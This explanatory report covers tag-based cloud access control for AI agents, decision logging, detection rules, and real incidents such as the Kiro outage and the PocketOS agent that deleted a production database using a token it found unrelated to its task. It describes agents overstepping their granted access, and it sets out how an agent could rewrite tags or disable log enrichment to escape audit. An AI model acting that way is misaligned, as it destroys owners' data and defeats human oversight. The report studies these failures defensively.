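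The record should also list missing attributes, since a rule that denies deletion when `env=production` does not block it when the `env` tag is missing. If a language model assigned a value, as in MetaPermit, the record should include the model's name and input text.

### A deletion that leaves the inventory clean

Suppose the company runs the agent on AWS, lets it terminate machines tagged env=sandbox, and has mistakenly given it permission to change any tag. This time, build-7 has the correct tag, env=production.

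| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent changes `env` from production to sandbox on build-7 and its disk |
| 10:02 | The agent terminates build-7, and AWS keeps the disk |
| 10:05 | The agent changes the disk's tag back to production |
| Midnight | A program lists every resource and checks its tags |

The midnight inventory shows nothing wrong. Build-7 no longer exists, so it cannot have a wrong tag, and the disk has the same tag as the night before. The inventory lists one fewer machine, but deleting machines is the agent's job.

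A reviewer needs four records to explain the deletion. The previous night's inventory shows that build-7 was a production machine. The tag-change log shows who wrote `sandbox` at 10:00, but the request contains only the new value, so the old one has to come from the inventory. The deletion entry shows that the same role terminated the machine at 10:02, and the access policy's history shows that the rule in force at the time tested `env`. A reviewer who matches these records by role and machine and puts them in time order can see that the agent made the change that allowed the deletion.

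This is still an inference. The reviewer has to rule out other grants that would have allowed the deletion anyway and assume that the new tag had taken effect by 10:02. On Google Cloud, where a tag change can take about seven minutes, the reviewer could not tell from the times alone which value the platform used.

The company can have the inventory list each machine deleted since the previous night, with its last recorded tags. Build-7 would then appear as a deleted production machine. The list would not include a machine created and deleted on the same day.

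### What AWS records about an agent's call

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records calls to AWS services as events. AWS distinguishes management events, such as creating or deleting a storage bucket, from data events, which concern actions within a resource, such as reading a file.

If an agent uses one of the MCP servers that AWS manages, the server's name appears in the `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` fields of the log entry. AWS's sample entry still gives the identity as DeveloperRole but has `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` in place of the caller's network address, so it shows whose credentials the agent used but not which computer it ran on. `invokedBy` seems the safest field to search, because a program that calls AWS directly can put any name in `userAgent`.

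These entries can be missing if a company hasn't turned on data-event logging. AWS classifies calls that come through its MCP servers as data events and tells customers to turn on that logging to capture them. Taken literally, this means a company that logs only management events would have a record when a developer terminated build-7 but none when an assistant did so through the AWS MCP Server. AWS's sample entry doesn't confirm this, because it is a file read, which would be a data event anyway. A company should therefore check by having an agent terminate an empty test machine and seeing whether the log records it.

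A company that runs its own MCP server has to check two log events. The event for AssumeRole, the call that issues temporary credentials, records the session tags, such as AccessType=AI, under `requestParameters.principalTags`. A later deletion is recorded in a separate event, and AWS suggests linking the two by session name. But AWS's sample code names every session `mcp-server-session`. If ten copies of the server ran that code at once, the name alone would not show which session deleted build-7, so the server should generate a new name for each task.

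If the agent bypasses the MCP servers and runs a shell command with the developer's credentials, none of these fields identifies it.

### Can the log include the tag as it stood?

According to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake now supports event enrichment and expanded event size* (2025), customers have been able since May 2025 to add resource tags and some context keys to events in CloudTrail Lake, the part of CloudTrail that stores events for searching. With this option on, the record of the deletion at 10:02 could include the tag env=sandbox in a field called `eventContext`.

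CloudTrail can add resource tags to events, but AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys* warns that an event for a deleted resource may have no tags. Tags changed after the resource was created may also appear late, and AWS expects delays for 19 services, including S3, DynamoDB and Lambda. CloudTrail collects the tags itself instead of receiving them from the access decision, so an event could show `env=production` when the access rule had read `env=sandbox`. That would mislead a reviewer more than a blank field.

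AWS records a selected context key only if it was relevant to the access decision, so the entry shows which of the selected keys were used in the decision. But AWS's list of 22 supported keys does not include the two that identify MCP servers, and EC2 is not on its list of supported services, so the record of build-7's deletion would not contain either MCP key.

Someone can also disable the feature without touching the log. If an administrator changes or deletes the role that CloudTrail uses to look up tags, AWS stops adding tags to events. An agent that can manage roles could therefore keep evidence of its own tag changes out of later events, so the company has to protect this role as well as the tags.

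New customers can no longer use the feature, because the tags appear only in CloudTrail Lake, which AWS closed to new customers on May 31, 2026. The ordinary logs that CloudTrail delivers do not include them. Existing customers can continue, but AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* explains that a company that set up Lake account by account cannot extend it to accounts it adds later. This is awkward if the company puts its sandbox in a new account for safety.

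AWS recommends replacing Lake with its monitoring service, CloudWatch, which it says provides Lake's current capabilities. But AWS mentions enrichment only in general terms in its comparison of the two and doesn't name resource tags. A new customer would need to test whether CloudWatch's enrichment includes these tags before relying on it.

The company could instead have the software around the agent read the machine's tags just before each deletion and write them to a log that the agent cannot edit. The tag could still change between the reading and the decision, but the log would preserve a value that AWS may omit and would not depend on CloudTrail Lake.

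### Looking for the sequence

A company can also search its logs for suspicious sequences without having full decision records. Mitiga published a rule for detecting the attack it had demonstrated on Google Cloud, written in Sigma, a common format for such rules. The rule looks for three things in order, within 15 minutes:

1. Someone reads an access policy or lists tags.
2. Someone attaches a tag to a resource.
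3. Someone carries out a privileged operation.

Mitiga notes that each step is common and not suspicious on its own. The rule needs work before a company can use it. Mitiga describes the last step as an action by the same principal on the same resource, but the published condition checks neither, so three unrelated employees could trigger the rule. The list of privileged operations is a placeholder with two entries, both of which change access policies. As published, the rule would miss the deletion of a machine. It would also miss the removal of a public IP address, which was the privileged action in Mitiga's demonstration.

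The rule would also miss an agent that waits 20 minutes, removes a tag to escape a deny rule, or skips the first step because it already knows which tag it needs.

False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem with agents than with people. A tagging agent lists tags and attaches them all day. Suppose it attaches 200 tags a day and also carries out four privileged operations an hour, at random times. On average, one operation falls within 15 minutes of each new tag, and the chance of at least one is

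1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%.

The rule would then raise about 126 alarms a day. If it also required the operation to be on the machine that received the tag, and the agent spread its work evenly over 200 machines, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 0.5%, or one a day.

Real work is less random, and an agent that launches a machine, tags it and then configures it would match the stricter rule every time. Exempting the agent would stop the alarms, but the rule would then no longer cover the identity most able to change its own access.

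A better test is whether the new tag made the difference. Let A be the attribute values when the agent acted and A′ the values before it changed the tag. The company should investigate if

P_v(q, A) = allow and P_v(q, A′) = refuse.

Changes to cost-center tags would never raise an alarm, because they do not affect the access decision. The agent could not avoid an alarm by waiting 20 minutes. The test would still flag machines that the agent had just created and tagged, but the company can use their creation records to exclude them. The test requires the old and new tag values and the policy version, which is another reason to keep them.

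### Policy engines that report their reasons

Some companies use a separate policy engine to decide whether an agent may call a tool. Two common engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, can report which rule determined the decision.

Cedar returns a decision for each request, along with a list of the policies that determined it. Amazon's hosted version does the same, according to AWS's *is-authorized*. The application has to collect all the relevant attributes and pass them to Cedar, so it can log the exact values it passed.

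Open Policy Agent can write the log itself. According to its *Decision Logs*, each entry includes a unique identifier, the input, the result, the time and the revision of the policy files. If a rule fetched outside data for the decision, the entry can include that data too, so a reviewer can replay the decision later.

| Part of the decision record | Cedar's response | Open Policy Agent's log |
|---|---|---|
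| Result | Included | Included |
| Rule that decided | Included | Included if the rules have identifiers or labels |
| Policy version | The application has to add it | Included for policy files with a revision |
| Attribute values | The application has to log them | Included, unless masked |
| Who wrote each value, and when | Only if the application adds it | Only if the input contains it |

A rule's text can change while its name stays the same. In Cedar, a company can create many policies from one template, and editing the template changes all of them at once. If a record names only the policy, a reviewer could find the current wording instead of the wording that allowed the deletion.

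Docs.rs' *Struct Diagnostics*, the reference for Cedar's programming interface, explains that the list of policies that applied to a request is empty if none did. The diagnostics also include a list of errors, which the application should log. Cedar's documentation warns that without a schema, which declares each attribute's type, a type mismatch can cause errors or incorrect decisions.

Open Policy Agent's log can have gaps because companies can remove material from it. Masking deletes or replaces sensitive values and records which fields it changed. Drop rules keep whole decisions out of the log. One of Open Policy Agent's examples drops every permitted request of a certain kind, but a reviewer would need those entries after a wrongful deletion. A company can also limit how many decisions it logs per second, and the engine discards the rest. An agent that makes thousands of calls in a few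 seconds could, by accident or on purpose, prevent its one important decision from being logged. Deletions should therefore have their own log without a rate limit.

In May 2026, Open Policy Agent began letting rule authors add labels, such as the responsible team, that appear in the log when the rule is used. The labels help a reviewer find someone who can explain the rule.

Neither engine can determine who attached env=sandbox, but the company can supply the tag's last writer and the time of the change as further attributes. A rule could then refuse any deletion permitted by a tag that the caller wrote, and the log would contain the evidence for the refusal. This works only for calls that go through the engine. EC2 uses AWS's own rules, so if the agent calls EC2 directly, neither engine makes a decision or records one.

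### What the AuthZEN standard covers

A company with several policy engines would like them to produce comparable records. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0*, known as AuthZEN after the working group that wrote it, partly helps with this. It defines the request an enforcement point sends to a decision point to check whether a subject may carry out an action on a resource, and the response it gets back. A company could therefore replace one engine with another without rewriting its applications. *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) reports that the foundation's members approved the standard by 81 votes to one, with 25 abstentions.

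The standard does not cover what happens inside the decision point. Logius' *Dutch government profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API*, from the Dutch government's digital services agency, repeats that the policy language, architecture and state management are out of scope. A draft from the OpenID Foundation (2024) allowed but did not require an answer to include the policies used and the reasons for the decision, so an engine could comply by returning only "true". A company that buys an AuthZEN product still has to ask what the product records.

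In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two newer drafts that apply more directly to agents. One covers authorizing MCP tools, and the other covers requesting approval when a policy cannot yet allow an action. Under the approval draft (OpenID Foundation, 2026), the enforcement point normally uses an approval to request a new decision, not to grant access directly. A reviewer could use the draft's fields for an evaluation's identifier, time and reason to connect the original refusal, the person's approval and the final permission to delete build-7. The draft has no comparable link to the person or program that wrote the machine's tags.

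### How many organizations can audit their agents?

Illumio, a company that sells software for limiting which systems can connect to one another, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets and published the results in October 2026. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% said their organizations now leave to AI some decisions and actions that a person had to approve the year before. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

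If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 21% of the organizations had handed over such decisions without being able to audit everything their agents did. The share could be much higher, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

Illumio benefits from the conclusion that companies should restrict what agents can reach, and the answers are the respondents' own estimates. The answers also depend heavily on the wording, as the gap between 84% and 49% shows. Even 49% probably overstates how many could explain an access decision, because a company can log every deletion without recording the tags that allowed it.

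The survey also found that 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). At those organizations, an agent might write the policy as well as the tags, so the decision record would also need to include the author of each policy version.

An organization can test whether it can show why access was allowed by picking one machine that an agent deleted last month and trying to fill in every row of the decision record. The hardest row to fill is likely to be who last wrote each tag, especially if the tag is older than the logs.

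## What do cloud access incidents show about the size of the problem?

The Build-7 machine is invented, so the example can show how a wrong tag leads to damage but not how often that happens. Real incidents are better evidence if someone has established what failed. The fault may lie in a tag, a role with too many permissions, a token (a secret string that a program presents to prove it has access), a trust setting that lets an outside company in, or a record such as a Terraform state file.

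### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, failed for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that report. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

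Amazon replied that a misconfigured role, not AI, had caused the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon called Kiro's involvement a coincidence, but in these statements it did not deny that Kiro made the change. The agent chose to request the deletion, and the platform allowed it because the role permitted it. On either account, a narrower role would have prevented the interruption.

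Amazon has not said how the role was misconfigured. Somebody may have granted a permission outright or written a condition that tested the wrong value. It is also unclear from either account whether Kiro deleted the environment the engineers meant it to change, and why recovery took 13 hours. According to an AWS statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. Either an engineer approved the deletion or somebody had changed that setting, and neither account says which.

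TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it. A bad tag could therefore have been the cause, though "broader permissions than expected" sounds more like a role that allowed too much. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, but that doesn't show which mistake occurred, because a second reviewer could catch either one.

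### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It found that a credential did not match.
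2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
4. It sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the production volume. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

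The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume, so PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and had not checked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation whatever led to the action. Neither Crane nor Railway explains where the agent got the production volume's ID. If it came from a staging configuration file, a wrong record also contributed to the deletion.

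### What the token allowed

Crane believed that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each was "effectively root", meaning it gave full control. Abdelwahab disputes this in the company's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to a single environment. The PocketOS token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

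Crane and Abdelwahab each seem partly right. The scopes that Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works but not what it can do there. If the custom domains belonged to PocketOS's live services, as seems likely, a token for managing them would have had to cover production, so even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the production volume. Crane's complaint that nobody could create a token for domains alone is still valid.

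*Claude didn’t go rogue. Permissions did*, from the identity security industry group IDSA, adds that nobody gave the agent this token. The agent had permission to read files, and one of them contained the token. A company calculating an agent's effective reach therefore has to include the access granted by every credential the agent can read. Here, an agent working in staging could reach the whole account.

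### Why correct environment tags would not have helped

Railway already separates production from staging, and nothing in either account suggests that it had recorded the volume under the wrong environment. The record simply played no part in the decision. For a token k that covers an account and a volume v, Railway's rule amounted to this:

allow if account(v) = account(k).

The volume's environment does not appear in the rule. PocketOS could have tagged every volume correctly, and the request would still have succeeded. With a token limited to one environment, the rule would have been closer to

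allow if env(v) = env(k).

A staging token would then have failed on the production volume. The environment would have become a governing attribute, so a mistake in it would have mattered as much as the env=sandbox tag on build-7.

A tag that no rule checks protects a resource only if the caller reads it and acts on it. A visible production tag might have warned the agent if it had looked up the volume before deleting it, but by its own account it did not.

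### How PocketOS got its data back

Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The agent's request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

Until that week, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made through its dashboard, so that customers could undo them, but it carried out deletions requested through its API immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1 that API deletions now have the same delay. The delay limits the damage a broad token can do, but it doesn't narrow the token's permissions or stop an agent from copying data.

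The gap was already known. In the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletion requests erased data immediately and permanently, and the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

### The Qubole intrusions

The thefts from customers of Qubole, a data processing platform, did not involve an AI agent, but they are a useful comparison because the customers had put conditions on access and the attacker met all of them. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), from the cloud security company Wiz, describes how customers usually give such platforms access. The customer creates a role in its own AWS account and writes a trust policy that lets the platform's account use the role. The policy normally also requires an External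 ID, a code that the platform must present with each request.

Between October 14 and 26, 2026, an attacker used credentials from Qubole's AWS account to take on these roles at one customer after another. Every request that Morrow and colleagues attribute to the attacker contained an External ID, and every one succeeded. The attacker then listed the storage buckets each role could reach and downloaded their contents, sometimes whole buckets. The attacker also collected passwords and keys stored in three other AWS services.

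*Inside the Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by Sentra, the data security company that discovered the campaign, reports that the attacker broke into more than a dozen organizations and that dozens of Qubole customers were affected. In the attacks Sentra examined, the attacker changed and deleted nothing. The attacker did not need to rewrite any tags, because the roles could already read nearly all the data the attacker wanted.

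The External ID failed because, even when implemented correctly, it cannot stop somebody who has both the supplier's credentials and the codes. It is a separate code for each customer that prevents one customer from tricking the supplier into using another's role, a problem known as the confused deputy. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* found that 37% of 90 suppliers had implemented the code incorrectly and that a further 15% did not check it properly on their servers.

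| Condition on the role | Was it in force? | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The caller belongs to Qubole's account | Yes | The attacker had credentials from that account |
| The caller presents the right External ID | Yes | The attacker presented it every time |
| The request comes from Qubole's usual network | No, since the requests succeeded | Would have blocked requests from the attacker's rented server and VPN |
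| The customer still uses Qubole | No | Would have closed the unused roles |

The last condition had gone out of date. In most of the environments that Morrow and colleagues observed, the attacker's requests were the only use of these roles by Qubole's account in October. Sentra reports that the roles had been dormant since the spring and that it had already flagged one of them as unused. A rule that removed any supplier's role after 90 days without use would have removed them before the attack. Cloud platforms do not detect when a contract ends, so somebody has to remove the trust policy or set up a program to remove it.

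A stale trust policy resembles tag drift because both leave access decisions based on outdated information, but the two need different fixes. Correcting the tags on a customer's buckets would not have stopped the attacker from using the role.

Ending the trust is only part of the response. Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026) points out that replacing credentials does not end temporary sessions that AWS has already issued. It also reports a separate campaign from October 8 to 11, in which someone used customers' own AWS keys. Investigators have not definitely linked that campaign to the Qubole incident.

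### What failed in each incident?

The table also includes two incidents with other causes. In the DataTalks.Club deletion, an agent used the wrong state file. In the other incident, a Microsoft 365 fault let Copilot summarize emails despite their labels.

| Incident | What failed | Did a wrong or rewritten tag cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | A role, according to Amazon | Not established |
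| Copilot, early 2026 | Enforcement: the software ignored correct labels | No |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A record, combined with broad credentials | No |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token that covered the whole account | No |
| Qubole, October 2026 | Trust settings that customers had not removed | No |

Narrower permissions would have prevented or reduced the damage in four of the five incidents. The Copilot incident is the exception, because Copilot used only emails that the person asking could already read.

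In the PocketOS case, a rule that checked the environment could have helped. A missing rule is a different fault from a wrong tag, so cleaning up tags would not have fixed it. A company that responded to these five incidents by auditing its tags would have left the main problem in place.

Very broad credentials are also easy to find. In August 2026, researchers at Truffle Security reported more than 9,300 publicly accessible AWS keys that still worked (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*). *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 768 gave full control of an account, including 526 root keys, which belong to the account's owner and which ordinary access policies cannot restrict. An agent that found one in a file would not need to change a tag to gain access. These figures do not show how many of the keys were misused.

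### Cyera's 188 cases

Five incidents are too few to show how common each cause is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data security company Cyera, draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from incident databases, research, the security press and discussion threads. Some also came from GitHub issues, where users report software problems, according to a post by Cyera. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of damage by AI agents, including 188 in which no outside attacker took part.

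They then divided the cases by type:

| Type | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards or privilege escalation | 59 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |
| Deletion of data or code | 65 |
| Disruption of services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption of data or results | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

The numbers add up to 218, not 188. Some cases may belong to more than one type, or the table may cover a different set, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. They also give 188 in one place as the number of cases without an attacker and in another as the number that involved companies' production systems.

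A bigger limitation for comparing causes is that most of the types describe what happened, not why. Halamish and Tokarev state that they classified the cases by impact. Only the first row, with 59 cases, comes close to describing a cause, and it combines agents that had no access limits with agents that got around their limits. None of the types covers tags or labels. PocketOS is listed among the deletions, although the token made the deletion possible. If an agent had deleted build-7 because of a wrong tag, that case would have gone in the same group.

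The collection also contains some errors and loosely related cases. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had announced the recovery a month earlier. They also leave out Amazon's explanation of the Cost Explorer interruption. They call the collection relevant to enterprises, but their examples include a user's own Windows computer and robotaxis that stopped in traffic.

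Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) presents the risk in connection with the launch of the company's product Agent Guardian. This commercial interest does not make the cases false, but it gives Cyera a reason to count them generously. The sources probably distort the picture more, because people post about a wiped database but few write up a wrong permission that they noticed and corrected. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge this and expect access control failures to be among the most underreported.

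They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but growing press attention would also have raised the count. The collection is good evidence that agents cause real damage without an attacker, but it cannot show what share of that damage comes from bad tags, or even from broad permissions.

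### How many incidents did a wrong tag cause?

None of the incidents described above has been shown to result from a wrong or rewritten tag. The DataTalks.Club incident comes closest, but the wrong record there was a state file, not a tag. Mitiga's relabeling attack was only a demonstration.

Finding no incidents caused by wrong tags is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because the sample is so small. It has four incidents, leaving out Cost Explorer, whose cause is disputed. If wrong tags caused a quarter of all cloud access incidents, a random sample of four would still include none caused by wrong tags about 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). These four are also not a random sample, since they became known because the damage was dramatic or because a security company investigated.

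The number of published tag incidents that one should expect in a year is roughly

N × u × f × r,

where N is the number of agents that could do serious damage and u is the share of them whose access depends on a governing tag. For those agents, f is the yearly chance that a wrong tag leads to serious damage, and r is the chance that somebody publishes the case with its cause. A low risk means a small f. But limited use of tags (a small u) or poor records (a small r) would produce the same silence.

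Suppose, for illustration, that N is 1,000, u is 5%, and f and r are both 10%. Five agents a year would do serious damage because of a wrong tag, but the public would learn of only one such case every two years on average. Companies that relied on tags would face a considerable risk that rarely appeared in the news.

A wrong tag adds little danger when an agent already has broad permissions, as in the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents, because the agent can do the damage anyway. These incidents shouldn't reassure a company that uses tags to limit its agents' access, because none of them involved an agent restricted by a tag.

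**Limited use** has some indirect support as an explanation. For example, AWS's tag-based control for ordinary S3 buckets is recent and off by default. No source cited here measures how many companies let tags decide what their agents may do, so u is unknown.

Public records of known incidents often omit or blur the cause. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, mentions neither the token nor the recovery. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro's changes as unauthorized, although the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) notes that Amazon disputes the cause, but its automatic classification lists the event under "lack of capability or robustness". Someone searching these entries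 for permission errors could miss both incidents, and Cyera drew on both databases.

Companies' own documents are not always better. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an internal Amazon document about a later series of outages. The document originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but according to CNBC, somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. An outsider cannot tell whether the edit corrected a mistake or removed a finding.

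A tag error would be even easier to miss. A company could truthfully report it as "misconfigured access controls", the phrase Amazon used for Cost Explorer. If the company's logs don't preserve the tag's value, the company itself might never find out that the tag was wrong.

Limited use and poor records therefore explain the lack of cases at least as well as low risk does, though the evidence is not enough to tell how much each contributes. If companies replace broad roles and tokens with tag-based access, u will rise, and wrong tags could cause a larger share of the remaining incidents even as total damage falls.
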